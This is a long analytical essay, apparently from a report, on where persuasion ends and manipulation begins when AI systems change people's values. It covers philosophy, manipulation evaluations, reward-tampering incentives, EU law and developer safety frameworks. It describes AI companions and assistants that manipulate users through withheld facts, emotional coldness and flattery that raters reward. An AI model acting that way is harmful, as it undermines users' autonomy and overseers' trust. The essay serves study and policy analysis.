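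The tutor is the hardest case. One company might leave out the other side because it thinks the subject is too difficult for a twelve-year-old. Another might leave it out because its tests showed that balanced lessons persuade fewer students. On Klenk's account, only the second company manipulates the boy, even though both give him the same lessons and a parent who read them all could not tell which company had written them.

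Faced with such cases, some philosophers have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that influences resemble clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary, and that most of the milder kinds are harmless. Sophie Gibert (2023) thinks that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On her view, the tutor case depends on whether a child has a right to hear the other side, which is a more manageable question. But answering it requires working out what rights people have over how their own values are formed.

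### Why values are harder than beliefs

A woman who resents how an assistant persuaded her of a fact can still check it, and keep the belief if it is true. Evidence can't confirm a new value in this way, so she has to judge it by her other values, which the assistant may also have changed. This is a problem above all for Noggle's and Renzo's accounts, which depend on knowing when an attitude is faulty or a reason is bad.

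Her old values are also an unreliable standard. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn against treating every departure from a person's initial state as harm, since people often change for the better without being manipulated. They describe attempts to estimate how someone would have changed without an AI system's influence. That may be possible for a few weeks of video recommendations, but nobody can say what a woman of sixty would have valued if she had grown up without AI.

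The endorsement test can avoid both difficulties because it depends on whether the person herself approves of the change, but it is hard to decide when to ask her.

A person's later approval of a change in his values is weak evidence that the change was legitimate, because the process that changed him may also have produced the approval. Suppose the companion convinces the man that he owes his mother nothing and that he was lucky to have a friend who made him see it. He will approve of the change whether or not it was legitimate, as devoted cult members approve of theirs. Disapproval would be more informative, because if he regretted the change even though the companion had encouraged him to welcome it, something had probably gone wrong.

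Approval beforehand is much harder for a persuader to fake, but requiring it would rule out a great deal of moral growth. A slave-owner in 1800 would hardly have agreed to read books he knew would turn him against slavery. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, such as having a child, which change what a person cares about in ways she can't foresee. Someone who has never been a parent can't properly judge whether to approve of the values she would have as one.

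Counting both earlier and later approval sounds fairer. Tomašev and colleagues also cite Richard Pettigrew, who proposes that a rational person whose values change should be guided by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. He offers this as a guide to choice. As a test of legitimacy, it would have a weakness that a few invented numbers reveal. Suppose that a woman's past, present and future selves would all rate a life without a certain conversion at 6 out of 10. If she converts, her past and present selves would rate the result at 2 and her future self at 9. If the future self has a weight of *w*, the average for converting is

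2(1 − *w*) + 9*w*.

This exceeds 6 when *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If weights depend on years lived, a persuader can pass the test by converting people young and making them happy with the result. Requiring a score of 6 from each self would block this, but it would also bring back the slave-owner's veto.

A better option is to ask for prior approval of the process without specifying its outcome. The slave-owner might have agreed to hear the arguments on both sides and accept whatever conclusion they supported. Whether the change was legitimate would then depend on how it came about.

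### Tests of how a change came about

The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called preferences formed this way adaptive. For example, a daughter who can't afford to give up her job to look after her father might come to think that children owe their parents nothing. Her lack of options would then have changed her view without her noticing, whereas a Stoic deliberately trains himself to want only what he can have. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the options return. If the daughter inherits money and suddenly feels obliged to look after her father, her earlier view was probably adaptive.

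The companion produces sour grapes on purpose by making the man choose between its warmth and his sense of duty to his mother. If he went back to worrying about her once the companion was equally warm whatever he said, that reversal would be Elster's sign of sour grapes. But the sign only reveals shallow changes. The boy who learned about filial duty from the tutor would keep his view after the lessons ended, and so would anyone whose conversion was thorough. Elster mostly described how desires go wrong and did not fully define an autonomous desire.

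John Christman (1991) came closer to a definition in *Autonomy and Personal History*. On his account, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. The woman using the assistant would probably have objected if she had known how it was choosing facts, so a change in her values would fail his test. This result seems right, and it doesn't depend on whether her new values are good.

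The tutor's pupil shows the limits of this approach. As an adult he might not object to his education, since most children learn one side first, but he would be judging it partly by standards it gave him. A tutor that also taught him that loyal children don't question their teachers would win his approval without damaging his ability to reflect. Christman could rule out any upbringing that affects how people later judge it, but then hardly anybody's values would count as their own.

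Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In her view, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs the process and can slow it, stop it or change its course. She gives the example of three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and goes to concerts for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques on its members. Finley watches one video after another because a recommendation system keeps offering them. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between.

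Daniel also shows how someone can approve of a change in advance without already holding the new value. Ammann draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who thinks people can act on a partial grasp of something they do not yet fully value. A slave-owner uneasy enough to read one abolitionist pamphlet might be in this position.

By this standard, all three AI systems do badly. The man can delete his companion, but he would lose the only friend he talks to. The woman doesn't know that her facts were selected, so she can't correct the selection, and the boy can't choose his school's tutor. A strict reading would count much ordinary schooling as illegitimate too. Ammann calls her account provisional and says parenting and education still need to be worked through.

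A reader of Ammann's posts argued that some good changes can't be interrupted, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann accepted that her criterion would sometimes forbid good outcomes. For example, it would not allow anyone to press a button that magically turned everyone against war. But she thought giving up the criterion would risk much worse. Another reader rejected her starting point, arguing that people's ultimate values are the ones they would never want changed, so legitimate change must involve lesser preferences. This reader conceded that real people are confused about which of their values are ultimate.

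A more serious problem for Ammann's criterion is that a very persuasive system could change a person's values while leaving them free to quit at any time. Someone who has adopted an AI companion's values can still stop talking to it, but no longer wants to. The criterion works best early in the process, while the person still has some of their old doubts.

Leaving people's values alone is not a safe alternative. Ammann applies C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people who express a value as a simple measure stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Students who pursue grades, for instance, may lose interest in what first made them curious. An assistant that chose someone's hobbies and friends to fit a fixed summary of what he likes could similarly prevent him from discovering new tastes. If the woman's assistant protected her present view of filial duty from every challenge,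 it too would be deciding what she valued later.

### If moral argument is itself a kind of influence

All these tests assume a real difference between giving someone moral reasons and merely influencing her. In *Ethics and Language*, Charles Stevenson (1944) questioned how deep that difference is. As an emotivist, he thought moral language mainly expresses and influences attitudes. As a first approximation, he took "this is good" to mean "I approve of this; do so as well."

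Suppose two sisters agree on every relevant fact about their father's illness, but one says they must care for him and the other denies it. Stevenson held that facts can settle a moral disagreement only when it rests on a disagreement about facts. The sisters' disagreement doesn't, so each can only try to change the other's attitude by means such as emotive words, tone and example. Stevenson also recognised rational methods, which work by changing beliefs, but he thought any statement of fact could serve as a reason for a moral judgement if the speaker expected it to alter the listener's attitude. An AI system that sends whichever reply will move the listener most follows much the same rule.

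Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) attacked emotivism in *After Virtue* because it removes any genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative relations. He took the distinction from Kant. We treat someone as an end when we offer her what we consider good reasons and leave her to judge them, and as a means when we use whatever will influence her. Treating her as an end requires standards that do not depend on the speaker's wishes. If emotivism is true, no such standards exist, and offering reasons is just another way that may influence her. MacIntyre thought emotivism was false as a theory of what moral words mean, but largely right about how modern people use them. They talk as if appealing to impersonal standards while trying to get their own way.

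Stevenson had part of an answer to MacIntyre's objection, because he saw the choice between methods of changing attitudes as itself a moral question. An emotivist can therefore condemn lying, conditioning and emotional blackmail as fiercely as anyone else, and try to get others to condemn them. But the emotivist can't claim that this condemnation has a different standing from the controller's wish to convert people. MacIntyre's objection is fair on that point, though it doesn't show that an emotivist must treat all methods alike.

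Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can say that persuasion helps people respond to the moral reasons that really exist, and that manipulation hinders this. They can also make sense of the idea that a value can be mistaken, which Noggle's account requires. But a controller who feels sure of the moral truth may see any effective means of conversion as help. Realists can respond by agreeing with Renzo that accepting the right conclusion for the wrong reason is also a failure. They can add that a controller who may be wrong needs listeners who can still notice the mistake. Neither reply establishes whose moral views are true. If reflective people tended towards the same values, that might be evidence, but it is uncertain whether they would (*Could values spread by persuasion become permanent?*).

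Anti-realists can still point to facts about how an influence works that don't depend on moral truth. For example, the companion turns cold when the man disagrees, and the assistant leaves out facts the woman would want to know. The philosopher Allen Wood prefers to define manipulation by facts like these and argue separately about whether it is wrong. He wanted to improve moral argument in general, but anti-realists can adopt the same definition.

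Anti-realists can also appeal to a person's own standards. If the woman thinks people should hear both sides before making a serious decision, the assistant has made her fall short of a standard she accepts. This argument is strong as long as the persuader leaves most of her outlook alone. It weakens as the change goes deeper, because a system that also changed her standards would leave nothing of her own to judge it by. A realist could still say she had been led into error.

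Both camps can ask whether a method would have worked just as well for the opposite value. The companion's method would have, since it could use coldness to punish the man for neglecting his mother as easily as for worrying about her. An appeal to what his mother gave up for him supports only one side. This test distinguishes the companion from the tutor, but it doesn't show that the tutor isn't manipulative, because a capable system can usually find good arguments for either side.

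### Honest persuasion by one dominant party

A controller could pass all these tests. McKenna considers this favourable case, in which those who run persuasive AI offer genuine arguments for conclusions they accept themselves. He uses Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition, under which one party rationally persuades another if the persuader changes her attitude only by giving her reasons, she changes it because she recognises some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. McKenna treats whoever runs the system as the persuader, since the system itself may have no intentions. A controller could meet this definition in every conversation, even across a billion of them.

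McKenna still objects, because a few companies with persuasive AI could produce enough arguments to set the balance on any question they cared about. Most contested questions have good arguments on several sides, and people depend on one another to supply them. He calls this supply the marketplace of arguments and thinks it should offer a fairly representative sample. Letting a few companies set the balance would be a problem even if they had good intentions.

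A listener can respond sensibly to each argument she hears and still be led to the view favoured by whoever chose the arguments. Suppose she starts at even odds on whether children owe their parents care, and each good argument shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 towards the side it supports. If she hears five arguments on each side, she remains undecided. If one party supplies most of what she hears, so that nine arguments favour the duty and one opposes it, the odds become 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, and she is 96 per cent confident. Nothing she heard was false, but she mistakenly treated the arguments as a fair sample. If she had known who chose them, she should have given their number much less weight.

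The effect on a whole society could be worse than the effect on any one listener. McKenna takes up John Stuart Mill's view that people who know only their own side of a question know little even of that. A boy with a one-sided tutor can ask a neighbour what the other side thinks, but if every child in the country has the same tutor, there may eventually be no neighbour who knows. McKenna is unsure about the broader prediction that AI will cause people to lose the ability to reason for themselves, because nobody has explained step by step how it would happen. It is much easier to explain how a society could lose one side of an argument, since people only have to stop hearing it.

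One can reply that persuasion has never been equal. Great writers, national churches and successful reform movements have all dominated the arguments of their time, and few people now regret the success of the campaign against slavery. A good argument is no worse for coming from a rich company, and listeners remain free to reject it. This reply shows that unequal influence is not always wrong, but being free to reject an argument does not help listeners weigh the ones they never hear.

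The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom supports a different complaint. On his view, a master dominates a slave even if the master is kind and never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked. Ammann appeals to the same idea when she defends people's freedom to develop their own values. A controller that argues honestly today could start to mislead people tomorrow by changing a hidden instruction, so its listeners depend on its goodwill even while its arguments are honest.

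A defender of the controller might answer that honest argument is not interference, so the power to argue honestly can't be domination. This would be convincing if the controller could only have the system argue honestly, but the controller can also choose to have it withhold facts or turn cold when someone disagrees. Pettit's complaint would be much weaker if outsiders could inspect the system and listeners could easily hear from someone else. Whether outsiders could inspect it well enough is partly a technical question (*Can the line between persuasion and manipulation be measured and enforced?*), and hearing from someone else requires rivals who would argue differently (*Would it help if many parties held persuasive AI instead of a few?*).

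Rules for fair persuasion could reduce the controller's discretion, but McKenna expects people to fight over whether the controller was following the rules. In his example, health officials use AI to explain the benefits of a new vaccine, and people see either honest information or propaganda depending on whether they trust the vaccine. Disputes over values would probably be harder to settle, because many of the people judging whether a dominant persuader had been fair would have gotten their idea of fairness from that persuader.

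## Can the line between persuasion and manipulation be measured and enforced?

To enforce a rule against manipulation, a regulator needs a workable test, preferably one whose results people would accept whatever their view of the values at stake. The philosophical accounts do not provide one, because each depends on something hard to observe, such as a persuader's indifference to reasons or a flaw in a listener's beliefs. Researchers who evaluate AI systems have therefore had to look for things they can count or calculate.

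### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues sorted earlier definitions of manipulation by four properties: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They wanted to cover systems that manipulate people without any designer intending it, so they could not identify manipulation by the designer's intent alone.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would earn it more reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Suppose a developer rewards the lonely man's AI companion for every minute he spends talking to it. Arrows then run from its replies to his feelings about his mother, and from those feelings to its reward, because he has more free evenings to talk to it if he stops visiting her. The companion can therefore earn more reward by changing how he feels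 about her. Finding this incentive does not prove manipulation, since the system may never discover how to exploit it. A system can also manipulate without an incentive. For example, a language model may learn to make people feel guilty by imitating the novels and online arguments in its training data.

Intent would distinguish a settled strategy from an accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an influence if it seems to be planning how that influence will serve its objective. One possible test is to change what the system's actions achieve and see whether its behaviour adapts. If the companion stopped turning cool once coolness no longer kept the man talking, it had probably been doing so to keep him talking. Other definitions require knowing what a system expects its actions to cause, which researchers can't yet reliably determine from a language model's internals. Financial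 regulators already differ on whether to demand proof of intent, which the United States requires for market manipulation and the United Kingdom does not.

Covertness is hard to measure. The obvious method is to ask people what they noticed, but they may be mistaken, and asking whether a chatbot influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest instead measuring how well users understand the system. This may not help much, because a user could know exactly how language models work without knowing which facts about home care her assistant had left out.

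Harm is the hardest property to agree on. One definition says that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Almost everyone will agree that a chatbot harms her in this sense if it talks her out of her savings. But if it talks her out of a sense of duty to her father, people who believe in the duty will see a loss, and others may see a relief. Carroll and colleagues discuss using a form of the endorsement test. Meta, for instance, could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, though platforms have an interest in ignoring some of the answers.

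Any definition is also hard to test in practice. Outsiders rarely get access to systems in public use, and studying them usually breaches the user agreement. Researchers who build their own system and try it on volunteers face the ethical problem of manipulating them. Simulated users avoid this, but nobody knows how realistic they are. Carroll and colleagues rate long timeframes as a serious obstacle in both kinds of study with real people, which are the only studies where a slow change in values can be observed.

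### Do manipulative techniques work?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people. They define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They consider manipulation harmful in itself, even when it fails, and call this process harm. Outcome harm occurs when the manipulation works and the result is bad for the person.

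The study measured process harm and outcome harm separately. For process harm, it counted how often the model used any of eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. As a stand-in for outcome harm, it recorded changes in what participants believed and did.

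The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave a position from 0 to 100 on a question such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read cards that mostly argued for one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had secret instructions to move them in a particular direction. With half of these people, the model was also told to use specific manipulative techniques, and with the other half it was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

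All participants then gave a final position and could act on it by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and by giving up or risking some of their bonus payment. At the end, they learned that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened a view that suited the persuader | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the version told to manipulate did best | The cards beat the version told not to deceive |
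| Switched to the persuader's side | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | The version told to manipulate beat the cards and the other version |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Committed money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, using another language model that they had checked against human judgements. It detected at least one of the eight techniques in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent from the version told not to deceive. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably on any of the four policy outcomes.

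Some techniques may even have backfired. Participants were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. A model might also appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, in which case the guilt did not cause the failure.

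Results from one country were a poor guide to results in another. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to sign up or commit money, although fewer of them had strengthened their views. A developer that tested only for changes of opinion would have missed this greater willingness to act.

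The version told not to deceive is more troubling for anyone worried about values. It resembles the assistant that gave a woman only true facts about the burdens of home care. This version had a hidden goal and presented one side, but more than nine in ten of its replies contained none of the eight techniques. Philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence might object to all of its conversations. A developer that relied on counting techniques would rate it much safer than the other version, even though it was about as effective on policy. The outcome measures can't make up for this, because they also register honest persuasion.

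### Rewarding a system that can change its judge

Instead of looking for manipulation, a developer might train an assistant to do whatever is best by the user's values. This fails if the assistant can change those values. In the earlier example, converting the woman would score 2 by her present values and 9 by her later ones, while leaving her uninfluenced would score 6 by both.

| Whose values count | Leave her alone | Influence her | Better choice |
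|---|---|---|---|
| Her present values | 6 | 2 | Leave |
| Her later values | 6 | 9 | Influence |
| Both equally | 6 | 5.5 | Leave |
| Both, with double weight on the later values | 6 | 6.67 | Influence |

The rows differ only in their weights. More data on her preferences would not reveal the right weights, because the dispute is about which of her preferences to follow. Choosing the weights is a moral decision, even when an engineer simply accepts the default setting.

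Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain how this can happen. Standard models of a learning system use a single reward function to score everything that it does. Theirs also includes the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. If *R*(θ, *a*) is the score that a person in state θ gives to action *a*, a system that gets its reward from the person as she is at each moment will try to maximise

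*R*(θ₁, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₂, *a*₂) + *R*(θ₃, *a*₃) + …

over as many periods as it plans for. Recommendation systems trained on clicks work roughly like this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

In the example, the woman's present self would score the first period of influence at 2, and her changed self would score each later period at 9. Influence averages 5.5 over two periods, so the system leaves her alone, but 6.67 over three, so it influences her (the last two rows of the table). An engineer who extends the planning horizon from two periods to three doubles the relative weight of her later values, perhaps without realising it.

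Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person can change in only one way and can't change back. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if she would be happier on average afterward, by her new standards, than the system could ever make her by her old ones. A short planning horizon removes this incentive but may create others. Clickbait attracts users immediately but loses their trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead may choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

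Standard chatbot training is closer to counting only the values people hold after the AI has influenced them, because raters compare answers after reading them. If a rater approves of a reply because it contains flattery or its weaknesses are hidden, training still rewards that approval in full.

Counting only someone's initial values can also go wrong. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant trained to serve this ambition encourages him until he succeeds. He then finds that he hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition. In other cases, an assistant trained this way would resist any change of mind, even one the user had good reasons for.

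The researchers compare eight objectives and find that each one either rewards questionable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. One of their own proposals allows a system to act only in ways that every version of the person, including any she might become, would rate at least as highly as having no system. Influence fails this test in the example. However, the rule again gives the slave-owner a veto, and it gives one to selves that a person would be horrified to become. In many settings, the system could pass the test only by doing nothing.

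The numbers don't measure whether an influence is good. The scores of 2 and 9 could describe a woman joining a cult or a slave-owner turning against slavery. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, then show that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look welcome. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

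### Removing the incentive to influence

If designers can't say which values a system should encourage, they could try to give it no reason to encourage any. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world "delicate" if what we want from it is hard to specify and deliberate action could easily damage it. They suggest political beliefs as an example, and values seem to qualify too.

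Ordinary training rewards an assistant for everything its actions lead to. A path-specific objective leaves out any reward the assistant could earn by changing the delicate part, here the woman's values. The designers estimate how her values would have developed if the assistant had taken some default action, then score its real actions as if she held those values. In the worked example, assuming she would have kept her present values, influencing her scores 2 and leaving her alone scores 6. The assistant has no incentive to make her enthusiastic because it gets no credit for her later enthusiasm.

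Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated agent whose goal is to get an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short one. A chatbot trained this way would not try to weaken someone's sense of duty, but it might still take advantage if something else had weakened it.

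They also tested the method in a simulation of online recommendations, where users become more interested in the topics they see. It slowed the change in users' tastes but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. Even random recommendations shifted tastes slightly, and accurate ones shifted them more because they repeated the same topics.

The method therefore makes a system safe only if side effects do little damage, a condition the researchers call stability. They think political preferences might be stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove this. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested briefly shifted people's priorities without being told to, which suggests that some values are not completely stable.

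The proposal has other drawbacks. Designers need a model of how a person's values would change without the assistant, and experiments alone can't provide one for effects more than a step ahead. They also have to choose what to compare the assistant with, since the woman might otherwise have asked a rival chatbot, a priest or nobody, and each could have left her with different values. Deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice too. If designers count a child's interests as delicate, for example, an AI tutor would get no reward for helping the child come to love music.

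A path-specific objective can reduce value drift, or restrain a system that might otherwise acquire its own aims. But a developer who wants to train a system to convert people would not use one, so outside rules have to cover that case.

### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act was adopted in 2024. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

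A ban on deceptive or manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm could cover an AI companion that frightened a lonely man into handing over his savings. It would be much harder to enforce against an assistant that led a woman to move her father into a care home by telling her only some of the true facts. A regulator would have to show that selecting true facts is a deceptive or manipulative technique, that she would otherwise have looked after him herself, and that someone suffered significant harm, even though her father might be happy in the home.

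The ban is even less likely to apply to a one-sided AI tutor. A boy who learns a view of filial duty at twelve may not have to act on it until he is fifty, so for decades there may be no decision for a regulator to examine. The Act's preamble recognises harm that builds up over time, but it mainly mentions damage to health and finances. Akbulut and colleagues looked for effects well short of significant harm, partly because small harms to individuals might add up to a large harm to society.

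Personalisation makes proof harder still. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who notes that courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement. That question no longer helps when a system writes a message for one individual at one moment. A company may generate so many versions that it can't monitor them all or recover them later.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to addressing the worry about values. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks to assess for the most capable models. It describes this as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A campaign to change a country's values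 could fit this description even if it contained no lies. But someone would have to decide whether the change was a distortion, and the code leaves the initial assessment to the developer.

### What developers' safety frameworks cover

Large AI developers also publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Whether these frameworks cover persuasion has changed over time. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories, not including persuasion. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would deal with persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning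 or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The decision divided outside observers. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the framework no longer included persuasion even as a subject for further research, and regretted that other companies' frameworks lacked it too. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue ahead of society. An unnamed AI safety researcher told the magazine that terms of service seemed a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. He thought the risk was hard to test before release, and more ambiguous than the risk of AI helping someone build a biological weapon.

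The anonymous researcher's concern about testing was reasonable, as Akbulut and colleagues' mixed results later confirmed. But being hard to measure doesn't make a risk smaller. Terms of service also restrict OpenAI's customers but not the company itself, which can still change what its own products argue for.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does list harmful manipulation as one of four areas of risk, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The EU code names the same four, so European rules may well explain why harmful manipulation is included.

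Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework as a "critical capability level", a level of ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the new level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level "exploratory".

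Google's definition does not require lies or measurable injury, so it could cover persuasion that seems honest. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* places manipulation under misuse, which draws attention to people who abuse a model. That category fits less well if a model shifts its users' values as a side effect of training, or if Google itself chooses the direction of the shift. Everyday conversations about an ageing father may also never count as a high-stakes context, although a chatbot that has millions of them could change what a society thinks children owe their parents.

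In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter writer frontierrisk considered the framework's April 2026 version an improvement but complained that it still relied on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. This is a bigger weakness for manipulation than for most other risks, because a company does not want its model to help build a biological weapon but may profit from one that makes customers more loyal or more predictable.

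Outside auditors might make more progress by examining what a system tells people than by waiting to see how they change. An auditor could ask a chatbot about caring for a parent in a thousand ways and record which considerations it raised and whether its tone changed when the user disagreed. This could reveal the companion's coolness and the assistant's missing facts within days. The auditor would need access to the product people use, including any hidden instructions and its memory of long conversations. They would also have to decide what counts as a fair selection of considerations.

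## Could values spread by persuasion become permanent?

If an auditor finds that an AI tutor teaches only one side of the debate about filial duty, the auditor can press the developer to change the tutor, and its former pupils may still hear the other side. This remedy works only while somebody with power wants it, so values spread by persuasion could become permanent if a time came when nobody with power wanted to correct them.

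Persuasion might make values permanent by itself, by producing people who never reconsider them. Or it might determine which values powerful people hold when something else, such as an institution run by AI, makes those values permanent. There is little evidence that persuasion could make values permanent by itself. The second route requires much less of persuasion, because people would only have to hold the values until something else made them permanent.

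### Values that protect themselves

A value is self-preserving if holding it gives someone a reason to keep holding it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of a person who wants to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey. Most values are at least slightly self-preserving. For example, a woman who thinks she has a duty to care for her father will not want to become someone who would abandon him.

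A persuader can strengthen this effect by adding an idea that discourages reconsideration, such as the belief that doubting one's duty to one's parents already betrays them. Anyone who begins to doubt then feels guilty before hearing any argument. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that some ideas might be so contagious that people who merely consider them usually adopt them, and so resistant to further change that nobody escapes. They compare such ideas to "epistemic black holes". In the experiments on political persuasion, by contrast, most of the effect disappeared within ten months.

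Self-protecting values are most secure among people who rarely hear them challenged. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) investigated how AI could create such groups without anyone planning it. They drew on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. They then trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback, with one copy's audience 90 per cent Democratic and the other's 90 per cent Republican. On 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely, the two copies chose different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In a simulation where users also kept choosing between models, the models attracted different audiences, learned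 from them and moved further apart.

The 90 per cent figure came from a stress test, and gentler training made the copies differ on only 3 or 4 per cent of questions. Developers can also prevent most of the split, though a controller that wanted a closed circle would not do so. In a test on a smaller model, Törnberg and colleagues reduced the difference from about 32 to 4 per cent by training both copies on feedback from the whole population.

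Even a closed circle loses members. If one in a thousand gives up the value each year and nobody replaces them, half are gone in about 700 years. Lock-in, as defined at the start, lasts at least millions of years. For half the members to remain after even one million years, fewer than one in 1.4 million could leave each year. If members leave faster than that, someone has to keep persuading their descendants, which takes a very durable institution to keep the same persuasive tutor running, with the same lessons, for all that time. Persuasion by itself might hold values in place for centuries, as some religions have done, but it is hard to see how it could do so for millions of years.

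### Feedback between people and language models

People might also make one another's beliefs permanent by accident, through an AI system. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn what people believe, repeat it to them with added authority, and then learn from what people believe as a result.

In their mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking her own imperfect measurements and consults an AI system, which forms its estimate partly by combining everyone's beliefs. The system's answer partly repeats what she told it, but she treats it as independent evidence and so counts her own evidence twice. Her inflated confidence then feeds into the system's later estimates and spreads to everyone else.

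The outcome depends on the product

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂,

where *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the system gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the system's. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false answer.

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.11, so the product of the three numbers is 1.21. Each time old evidence travels from the people to the system and back, its weight grows by a factor of 1.21. After 50 trips, the first measurements count for nearly 14,000 times as much as they did originally. New measurements arrive too slowly to outweigh them, so early errors become permanent. If both weights are 0.09, the product is 0.81 and old evidence loses weight with each trip. In a larger group, smaller weights are enough to make errors permanent,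 though Qiu and colleagues point out that people may give each voice less weight as a group grows.

This model doesn't fit values well, because no measurement shows whether children owe their parents care. That makes the danger worse in one way, since even a group with little trust in AI has no steady evidence to correct its views. But people may also be less willing to defer to a chatbot about right and wrong than when estimating an unknown quantity.

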